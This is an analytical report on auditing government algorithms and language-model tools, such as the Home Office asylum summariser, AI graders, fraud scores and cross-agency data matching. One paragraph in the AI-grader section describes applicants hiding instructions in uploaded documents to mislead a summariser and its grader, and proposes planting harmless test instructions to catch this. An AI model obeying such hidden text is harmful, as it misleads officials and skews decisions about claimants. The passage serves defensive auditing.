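The lottery also raises an ethical problem because it could send people with low scores into a five-month queue. The office can avoid most of this harm by using the lottery only to release some flagged claims into the ordinary queue, and by checking a random sample of unflagged claims after paying them. It may overpay a few people as a result, but nobody waits longer for a first payment.

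A random sample of unflagged claims shows what the model misses. For example, two offices might each receive 100,000 claims and flag 3,140, of which 1,200 turn out to be bad. Each office would then check a random 2,000 of its 96,860 unflagged claims.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims among those flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Bad claims in the random sample | 37 | 4 |
| Estimated bad claims missed | 1,790 | 190 |
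| Estimated share of all bad claims caught | 40% | 86% |

The flagged claims look the same in both offices, but office B's model catches more than twice the share of bad claims. These estimates are rough because the sample contained only 37 errors. Office A's model could plausibly have missed between 1,200 and 2,400 bad claims, which would mean it catches between a third and a half of all bad claims. A larger sample would narrow the range, and the office would need one to compare groups of claimants.

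DWP already uses part of this design for advances. It mixes requests the model flags with a control group that includes random low-risk requests. The officials who check them see no risk rating and don't know that the model made the referral. DWP reports that fraud was 2.9 times as common among flagged requests as in a random sample combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

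That phrase cannot mean that half the sample was flagged and half was not. The sample's fraud rate would then be at least half that of the flagged requests, so the ratio could not be higher than 2. If DWP instead sampled the same fraction of each group, the sample represents all the requests that the model scored, and the share of fraud the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. It would catch 14.5% of the fraud if it flagged 5% of requests, and 58% if it flagged 20%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot tell how much fraud it misses.

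The department doesn't know exactly how much fraud there is either. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), then its most senior official, told MPs that it had no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. The department estimated the fraud in 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million. He said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and that the department's wider controls had prevented much more fraud.

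For the Universal Credit trial, the Department for Work and Pensions could divide its reviews at random between claims chosen by the new model, by the existing method and by lottery. Reviewers should ask for the same evidence in all three groups without knowing how each claim was chosen. For each group, the department could then compare the errors found per 1,000 reviews, including underpayments, with the number of people who had to prove that a correct claim was correct.

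## How can text drafted by a language model be audited?

Auditing a summary like the one in Helen Marsh's file requires someone to compare it with its source. The best-documented example comes from Britain, where the interior ministry (the Home Office) uses two language-model tools in asylum cases.

### What the Home Office's tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who decides the claim. The Asylum Policy Search tool works like a chatbot. An official asks about conditions in a country, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes and answers to earlier research requests.

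The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids that cannot decide a claim. Officials must open the full policy note as well as the search tool's answer. They must also read all the evidence in a case before deciding it, according to a minister's April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

The policy search tool and the summariser both write new text, so either can leave out or distort a fact. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital rights group Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The policy search tool became available to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summariser followed in April 2026.

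### What the pilots could and could not show

The Home Office tried the summariser in two decision-making units, first in May and June 2024 and again in September and October. Sixty officials used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 others worked without it in each phase. The policy search pilot ran in two other units from October to December 2024, with 50 users and 30 non-users. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and the officials logged their own cases.

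| | Summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Users who would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The figures on confidence rest on very few people. If they refer to the survey, 23% is six officials and 5% is two.

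Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found that the summariser did not make decisions better or worse. But that finding covers only summaries that passed the check, and officials now receive unchecked ones.

The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The Home Office assessed only a sample of the decisions. Even if it had assessed all 429 cases and found about half satisfactory, chance alone could have produced a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups, so a real fall in quality of that size could have been mistaken for chance variation.

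The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That is slightly too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

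It is unclear whether the tools have sped up the whole system. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing or a harder mix of cases could explain both changes.

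### What the checks after the roll-out found

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. According to Illingworth, who draws on the department's replies to freedom of information requests, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The figures do not account for the other 19. In a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, specialists failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

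A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Relevance, one of five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low mark for relevance cannot fail a summary by itself. The summary of Marsh's file, in which every line was correct, might well have passed. The 22% failure rate can include accurate summaries that were no help, so it isn't the share of summaries with factual errors. It can also leave out some summaries with serious omissions.

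Open Rights Group calls failure rates of 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. Both rates are a problem even if they don't reflect a rise. The summariser may have become worse, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the pilot's reviewers removed summaries for missing information and later reviewers used a different test.

The second review could also make the tool look better than it is. Specialists rechecked summaries that had failed or raised concerns, so they could correct a mistaken fail but would rarely find a mistaken pass. If 5% of the 139 passes were wrong, the number of failures would rise from 30 to 37, and the rate would be 18%.

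Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. This is an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000 cases, or four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. That total looks high, because the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reported only about 58,500 people's cases awaiting an initial decision in October 2025 (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). If the tool had summarised 20,000 interviews, the share checked would be 1%.

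That share has little effect on how precisely the error rate can be measured, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same precision for 70,000 summaries as for 20,000. But because so few were checked, almost every faulty summary stayed in its file.

How the specialists chose the 203 matters much more. Open Rights Group calls the process "dip sampling", a term for spot checks that need not be random. If the sample was random, its margin of error follows from a standard formula, where p is the failure rate and n the number of checks:

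p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.222 ± 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 / 203) = 0.222 ± 0.057

This gives a 95% interval of 16.5% to 27.9%. The Wilson method, which is slightly more reliable, gives 17% to 28%. If managers picked cases because they were difficult or easy to get, neither interval is a good guide to the rate across all cases.

The policy search gets less attention. The minister said in his April answer that specialists were continuing to test it, but his department confirmed in August that the tests had stopped, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In his July 2025 survey, 138 decision-makers gave a view on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant. Of these, 72 agreed that they were and 21 disagreed.

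Tuckett's inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An audit that sampled only the output of the two approved tools would have missed them.

The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", as quoted by Illingworth. But that is a better reason to audit them now, before officials use thousands more summaries.

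As of late October 2026, the borders inspector had not announced an inspection of the tools. His office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year.

### Five kinds of drafting error

A single failure rate combines errors that need different checks. The table shows how each kind could appear in a summary of Marsh's claim.

| Error | Possible example | How an auditor finds it |
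|---|---|---|
| Invention | A letter from an employer that is not in the file | Look for the source of every statement |
| Omission | No mention that she cannot sit for longer than twenty minutes | List the important facts first, then look for each one |
| Changed emphasis | "Could manage light work" in the first line, her pain in the last | Compare the prominence and certainty of each point with the source |
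| Wrong attribution | The surgeon's opinion presented as Marsh's own statement | Check who said it, as well as whether someone did |
| Outdated law | An income limit that the office has since replaced | Compare each rule with the version in force on the decision date |

The UK Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child because an official note supposedly showed they could return safely. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026). *СМИ* (2026), an account of a Guardian report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, adds that the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm the note's existence and that the judge saw signs of AI use. Nobody has established publicly whether either asylum tool was involved.

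The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. According to Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, the CPS told the court that AI had probably produced them and that the reviewing lawyer had not checked them properly. The error was found before the hearing because citations are easy to look up.

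Outdated information is harder to spot because it was once correct. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five public chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually right, but several chatbots gave the old asylum support rate of £8.86 a week, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. The Home Office's policy search draws on the department's own notes, which should reduce this risk, but only if the department keeps them current.

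Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. A reader can check a false statement against one page, but to find a missing fact he has to read the whole file, which the summary was supposed to spare him. A fluent summary also has no visible gap where the fact should be. Source references help readers catch inventions and wrong attributions, but even a perfect set doesn't reveal omissions. The Home Office left references out of its pilot summariser to keep it simple.

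An auditor should therefore measure two things separately:

support = statements the source confirms / all statements in the summary

coverage = important source facts in the summary / all important source facts

Suppose the summary of Marsh's file makes 20 statements, all correct, and includes nine of the ten facts that could affect her claim. Its support is 100% and its coverage 90%, but the missing fact would have changed the decision. An average of the two scores would hide this omission, so the auditor should also report how many summaries left out at least one decisive fact.

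The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that AI produced it. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, particularly the failure to inform applicants. No court has ruled on their argument. Auditors could show the summaries to a sample of claimants and their lawyers and ask what is missing.

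### Checking summaries against their sources

An audit of the Home Office's summariser could work like this:

1. The auditor draws summaries at random from a complete list of those the tool produced, with extra ones from risky groups such as long interviews, rarely spoken languages and refusals.
2. A specialist reads each transcript, without seeing the summary, and lists the facts that could affect the claim.
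3. Two markers work separately. Each traces every statement in the summary to a passage in the transcript, then looks for every fact on the list.
4. The markers grade each error by its possible effect on the decision.
5. A third specialist settles disagreements, and the auditor publishes how often the markers disagreed.

The risk groups in the first step should reflect how the model might fail. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that models trained largely on English-language, Western sources may misinterpret interviews with people whose first language is not English. This is a reasonable prediction, and the extra checks would test it.

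Oversampling risky groups distorts the overall rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose the tool has written 20,000 summaries, 2,000 of them risky, and the auditor checks 200 of the risky summaries and 200 of the others.

| | Risky | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries produced | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Summaries checked | 200 | 200 |
| Failures found | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 600 | 1,800 |

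The markers failed 80 of 400 summaries, or 20%. The tool's estimated failure rate is lower, at 2,400 in 20,000, or 12%, because risky cases make up half the sample but only a tenth of the tool's work.

Agreement between the markers also needs to be corrected for chance. Suppose each marker fails 20 of the same 100 summaries, and they agree on 86. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56. A kappa that low suggests the marking instructions are unclear. The Home Office's second reviewers failed only 30 of 56 summaries, which may point to the same problem.

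The Home Office already has a scale of error severity for the fourth step, which it uses to assess casework. A minor error would not affect the outcome, a significant one involves a serious weakness or omission, and a critical one makes the outcome unreliable. Marking summaries on the same scale would let the department compare errors in the summaries with those its officials make.

That comparison might favour the tool, because the human process is poor. Only 54% of asylum decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025, according to Tuckett's analysis. In a separate internal check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 lacked sufficient evidence. About a third of interviews also fell short. An audit of summaries would not reveal poor interviews, because a summary can match the transcript even if the interviewer never asked the important question.

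The sample size depends on what the office wants to claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 random checks with no failures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n checks would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. With one failure, the office would need about 470 checks in total for the same claim.

Small subgroups need their own samples. If only ten of the checked summaries came from Eritrean applicants and two failed, the failure rate for that group could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. In the pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics.

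### Repeated runs and paired files

Finding an omission in one summary doesn't show whether the tool makes it every time. To check, an auditor can run the same transcript many times with the stored prompt and settings. If 19 of 20 summaries of Marsh's file omit the twenty-minute limit, something in the instructions, the length limit or the model is causing the omission. If only one does, the omission happened by chance, and other officials will also receive summaries with chance omissions.

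Twenty runs can still miss a rare fault. If the tool omits a fact 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 runs will include it, and the auditor needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These runs also provide no evidence about other files, so they cannot replace the random sample.

The auditor has to repeat the work when the model changes. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it will retire GPT-4 in January. WIRED names GPT-4 as the basis of the asylum tools, while Open Rights Group names the later GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to replace the model, the failure rates from 2026 will no longer apply to its summariser. A newer model may do better, but the auditor would need a fresh sample to find out.

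An auditor can test for discrimination by copying a file, changing one characteristic such as the person's sex, and comparing the model's summaries of the two versions. Rickman (2025) did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using the care records of 617 older people from a London council. Summaries by Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a council could get biased or unbiased summaries of the same records depending on which model it bought.

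Changing the applicant's nationality in a test is more complicated in asylum cases because the danger a person faces depends on the country. The policy search should give different answers about Morocco and Eritrea, but the summariser should report the same events, dates and injuries with the same certainty. An auditor could choose interviews whose main events are plausible in both countries, change the place names and other details to match, and compare how many of the listed facts appear in each summary.

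Two summaries may also differ by chance, so the auditor needs many pairs. Suppose an office makes male and female versions of 200 disability files and checks whether each summary includes one decisive fact. In 176 pairs, the summaries show no difference because both include the fact or both omit it. In 18 pairs only the woman's summary omits it, and in six only the man's does. If sex made no difference, each of these 24 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. That is good evidence of a difference, although an auditor who tested 50 characteristics would expect about one such result by chance.

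### Can another AI system do the checking?

Reading 50-page transcripts takes a lot of time, so an office may want a second language model, often called an AI grader, to compare each summary with its source. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers and could change its choice when the order of the answers changed. Noticing that a summary omits one line of a medical file is much harder than judging which chatbot answer people prefer, so an office would have to measure its own grader's performance.

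As with a fraud score, people need to check some of the passes as well as the fails. Suppose a grader reads 20,000 summaries.

| | Grader fails | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Random sample that people check | 200 | 200 |
| Bad summaries in the sample | 120 (60%) | 10 (5%) |
| Estimated bad summaries in the group | 1,800 | 850 |

The grader catches about 1,800 of 2,650 bad summaries, or 68%. That would make it useful for finding summaries to correct, but an office that relied on it alone would unknowingly leave about 850 bad summaries in use. The grader marks 15% of summaries as bad, which is close to the true rate of 13% only because its false alarms roughly offset its misses.

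A grader built on the same model as the summariser may also overlook the same facts. If both treat a physiotherapist's note as unimportant, the grader will pass a summary that omits it. Giving the grader a specialist's list of facts would help, but the specialist would still have to read the file to write the list.

Instructions that applicants hide in their documents can mislead both systems at once. The risk is lower for the asylum summariser, which reads transcripts that the Home Office produces, than for a system like the one in Marsh's office, which reads whatever claimants upload. An auditor can plant harmless instructions in test files and see whether the summary or the grader's mark changes. The office can also find hidden text by comparing what its software extracts with what appears on the page. Scanning software and templates often leave hidden text in documents, so it isn't proof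 of cheating, and a person should look at it before the office holds it against anyone.

### When judges use AI to draft appeal decisions

A refused asylum seeker's appeal may also involve a language model. Britain's immigration tribunals have trained judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare for hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Copilot can summarise the evidence, build a timeline, list the disputed issues and put them into a decision template. The tribunals face a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals.

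Judges may not use Copilot for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions. The courts service says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate and takes no part in weighing evidence. But a list of disputed issues can shape a decision before anyone weighs the evidence. If Copilot leaves an issue off the list, the template has no heading for it, and the judge has to remember to add one.

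Judges may also use Copilot to check whether a draft decision deals with the evidence and arguments, and to identify omissions. This could catch a point that a tired judge forgot. The check works only if Copilot compares the draft with the original evidence. If Copilot uses its own earlier summary instead, it will miss any fact the summary left out, and the draft will appear complete.

An auditor could test this by removing one important fact from the summary of each of a set of closed cases, leaving it in the evidence, and asking Copilot to review a draft decision based on that summary. The share of removed facts that Copilot reports would show how far judges can trust the check.

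## What goes wrong when agencies share data?

A summary or a score also depends on records that the office did not create. The payroll data in Helen Marsh's file came from the tax authority, which had collected it from her employers. The employer that went bankrupt had left a gap in the data, and the tax authority passed the data on without explaining the gap, though neither office had broken its own rules.

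Data sharing can go wrong in four main ways. An agency may match a record to the wrong person, or use data for a purpose it doesn't suit. An error may remain in copied data after someone has corrected the original. Several agencies may also rely on one supplier's model and make the same mistake.

### Why agencies share data

Sharing can spare people a lot of paperwork. If Marsh's office had been able to search the insolvency register, it could have explained the gap without asking her for a year of bank statements. Sharing also exposes fraud that no single agency can see, such as someone continuing to collect a dead pensioner's payments.

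President Trump cited fraud as a main reason for Executive Order 14243 of March 2025, which targets "information silos". It instructs federal agencies to share unclassified records with each other and give designated officials full access to them. It also seeks data from state programmes that receive federal money.

Some barriers to data sharing exist to prevent abuse. Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, as The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reports.

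### Records matched to the wrong person

Agencies often lack a common identification number, so their software compares names, birth dates and addresses to decide whether two records belong to the same person. If the software attaches the wrong record to even 0.5% of 10 million people, it affects 50,000 of them.

A name and a birth date uniquely identify fewer people than one might expect. Among 1,000 adults who share a name and whose birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years (about 25,550 days), about 20 of the 499,500 possible pairs will also share a birth date. Requiring the same address would separate most of these pairs, but the software would then fail to link the records of people who had moved. A matching rule therefore produces false positives and false negatives, as a score's threshold does, and an official should be responsible for it in the same way.

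The IRS dropped the address check when it passed tax data to ICE. In 2025, ICE requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. By law, such a request must already include an address for the taxpayer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed an address if the name and taxpayer number matched, without checking it against the address ICE had supplied. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, 90.3% of them through this method. It later estimated that ICE's address information was potentially incomplete or insufficient for fewer than 5% of the people concerned.

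A name and taxpayer number will usually identify the right person together, so there may have been few false matches. But checking the address as well can catch a mistyped number that belongs to someone else with the same name. Even a correct match can produce an old address, and officers may then go to a stranger's home.

Homeland Security's list of suspected non-citizens on California's voter roll had more visible faults. *How Trump’s noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026) reports that investigators matched federal databases against voter data from at least 47 states, and that this data usually consisted of names, addresses and registration status but sometimes included birth dates. According to Business Standard's *42% of California voter names flagged by Trump admin not on rolls* (2026), two data scientists could not find 8,880 (42%) of the list's 20,930 people in California's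 current voter file.

Their analysis was part of a lawsuit against the government, but local officials also found problems. Los Angeles County checked 200 names and found that 112 had cancelled or inactive registrations, according to NDTV's *Trump Tried To 'Interfere' In US Polls With 'Non-Citizen Voters' List*. One possible reason is that the investigators used an old copy of the roll. In Nevada, the federal government cut a list of nearly 16,000 names to 185 after a manual review, and all 185 were citizens. Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026) puts the starting figure at 1,500 but also reports that Nevada found no non-citizen voters.

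### How Robodebt created debts that did not exist

A correctly matched record can still be unfit for the purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with income data from the tax office. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight because the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The scheme instead averaged a person's annual income across the year, and if they had received more in benefits than that average allowed, it treated the difference as a debt.

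Tom Reid, an invented casual worker, packs fruit for the same employer every year. He earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims benefit for the other 13, when he has no shifts. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | In season | Out of season |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
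| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged earnings | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$250 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$350 |

Reid earned A$20,800 in the year, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights. At that income, his benefit would fall by (800 − 100) × 0.5 = A$350 each fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights when he claimed, the scheme would calculate a debt of 13 × 350 = A$4,550, although he had reported his income honestly and owed nothing. An auditor who checked only the tax data would have found no mistake, because the annual income recorded there was correct.

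Averaging is reliable only if a person earns about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter. He wrote on Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

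According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), Robodebt reached back to 2010–11. People could therefore need payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt. To recover debts, the government deducted money from current benefits, used debt collectors and could take tax refunds, according to passages of the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia.

Counts of the people affected differ. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. Not all of them paid. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

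The legal flaw was the same as in Reid's case. An annual average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish that they owed money. The Federal Court made an order to that effect in November 2019, with the government's consent, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion the following year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Mothers testified about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt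 Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

A tribunal rejected income averaging in many appeals while the scheme was running. Those decisions helped the people who appealed, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

### Corrections that never reach the copies

Every extra source adds a chance of error. If an agency combines five independent sources and each is right for 98% of people, all five are right for about 90% of people (0.98⁵), and the other 10% or so have at least one wrong entry.

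Copied records cause a different problem. If all five sources copied their data from the same register, they would all be right about 98% of people and would all contain the same error about each of the other 2%. An official would probably take the matching records as confirmation. An auditor should therefore find out how many of the sources are original.

The American SAVE system shows how an old record can harm someone in a new setting. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements "SAVE" Program* (2025) describes an online service for government agencies. According to the Fair Elections Center's *Eligible Voters at Risk*, SAVE was originally meant to check people who applied for certain public benefits, and it searches other agencies' records because it holds no data of its own.

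After a March 2025 presidential order on elections, DHS expanded SAVE from a system with immigration data on about 26.5 million people to one with access to most Americans' personal information. Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database* reports that election officials can now search it in bulk with partial Social Security numbers. States made some 60 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026, by the government's count (Hutzler, 2026, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*).

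SAVE often fails to show that an immigrant has become a citizen, according to Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026), which draws on reporting by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Anthony Nel, a voter in Denton County, Texas, had 30 days to prove his citizenship after SAVE flagged him. His passport had expired, and the county cancelled his registration before he had renewed it. At least 12 of the 84 people flagged in Denton County were citizens.

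Justice Department lawyers argued that only a small number of naturalised citizens may have inaccurate records, Zeale reports. Even if they are right, a high share of flags can be wrong. Seven states checked about 35 million voters and flagged roughly 4,200. If one flag in seven was wrong, as in Denton County, SAVE wrongly flagged about 600 citizens, or one in 58,000 of the voters checked. Wrong flags make up a much larger share of flags than of voters checked because few non-citizens are on the rolls.

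The share also varies by place. It was just over 5% across the Texas counties that reported back, but that figure omits citizens who never replied. In Travis County, a quarter of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). Their proof hadn't reached the records that SAVE searched.

The Dutch tax authority kept FSV, a secret list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, until 2020. The country's data protection authority found that the list had no legal basis and contained wrong and outdated entries, and fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022. People on the list could be denied a payment plan for a debt, and those who didn't know they were on it could not ask for a correction.

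The same tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters in the childcare benefits scandal. It often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Nationality can affect whether someone is eligible, but the authority's risk model also used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators of fraud. In 2018 the authority still held records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

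### One supplier behind several agencies

Agencies that buy the same model can also share its errors, even if they exchange no data. Suppose three offices use unrelated fraud models, each of which wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three flag the same honest person is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If all three offices run the same model on the same data, the chance is 5%, 400 times as high. Marsh's payroll gap could then cost her a benefit, a tax refund and a housing subsidy. Each office has the same error rate in both cases, so separate audits would not reveal the difference.

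An appeal can also catch fewer errors when the agency and the judge use AI from the same supplier. The Home Office's asylum summariser uses an OpenAI model, and the Copilot tool that immigration judges may use comes from Microsoft, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Suppose each tool omits a decisive fact from 10% of its summaries. If the omissions are independent, both tools will miss the fact in 1% of cases, but if the tools have the same weaknesses, the figure could be as high as 10%. An auditor could measure the overlap by giving both tools the same evidence.

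A common model has advantages too, because agencies can share the cost of testing it and the supplier can correct a fault for all of them at once. To benefit, governments need a central list of which agency uses which version, so that when one office finds a fault, the others know to check for it.

### Legal limits on linking and matching

In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch system called SyRI, which linked data from several public bodies to identify people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use records including those on work, housing, debts and benefits. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and did not forbid linking data for that purpose. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not check how it worked. The court held that the law behind SyRI lacked sufficient safeguards and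 violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

American law has a more specific safeguard. Under 1988 amendments to the Privacy Act, agencies that match records to check eligibility for federal benefits need a written agreement. Before an agency cuts, stops or finally denies a benefit because of a match, it must normally do the following:

1. Verify the information independently. For income, this means confirming the amount, whether the person had access to it, and when they had it.
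2. Send the person its findings and explain how to contest them.
3. Wait for the response period to end, which is 30 days unless the programme's own rules set another period.

An agency's data integrity board can waive the verification for limited kinds of data, such as the amount of another federal benefit, if it is highly confident that the data are accurate. Robodebt would have failed the first step, because checking when Reid earned his money would have shown that he had no income while he was on benefit.

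The rule covers only federal benefits and some matches involving federal employees, so it probably doesn't apply when a state checks its voter roll or ICE asks for an address. Even for benefits, agencies and critics may disagree about whether the required paperwork is complete. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that the federal housing department's plan to check tenants through SAVE violates the Privacy Act because the department has not published an up-to-date matching agreement. OMB's government-wide guidance on AI does not fill the gaps. GAO found in March 2026 that it fully addressed only two of ten selected privacy challenges.

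American courts have therefore applied other laws to the recent exchanges, with mixed results. In June 2026, a district judge ruled that the expanded SAVE violated the Social Security, Privacy and Administrative Procedure Acts, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026). An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, but the Supreme Court then voted six to three to allow the system's use for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). In October, the same district judge ruled that the Justice Department had illegally passed states' voter data to Homeland Security, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

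| Dispute | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Expanded SAVE | In use since September while the government appeals |
| Transfer of voter data to Homeland Security | Ruled illegal in October |
| California's list of suspected non-citizens | Supreme Court refused on 2 November to have the ballots set aside |
| IRS–ICE agreement as written | Appeals court found it probably lawful in February |
| IRS procedure for answering ICE's requests | Appeals court upheld the block on 8 September |
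| ICE's use of the addresses it already has | Blocked since February, with the government's appeal pending in mid-September |

The two IRS rulings came from the same appeals court and do not conflict. The written agreement followed the tax code's conditions, but an auditor who read only the agreement would have missed the problems with the procedure the IRS put into operation. The procedure did not require ICE to supply a real address, and it did not limit disclosure to people directly engaged in a criminal investigation. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 results. According to the ruling, as quoted in The Straits Times, the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

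### How to audit a chain of agencies

Rahman and colleagues found that people who tried to repair a mismatch themselves sometimes failed because the institutions had no shared standard, nobody was responsible for the transfer, or the route for updating a record was closed. They propose a cross-agency audit that follows a person's record from its origin to the decision.

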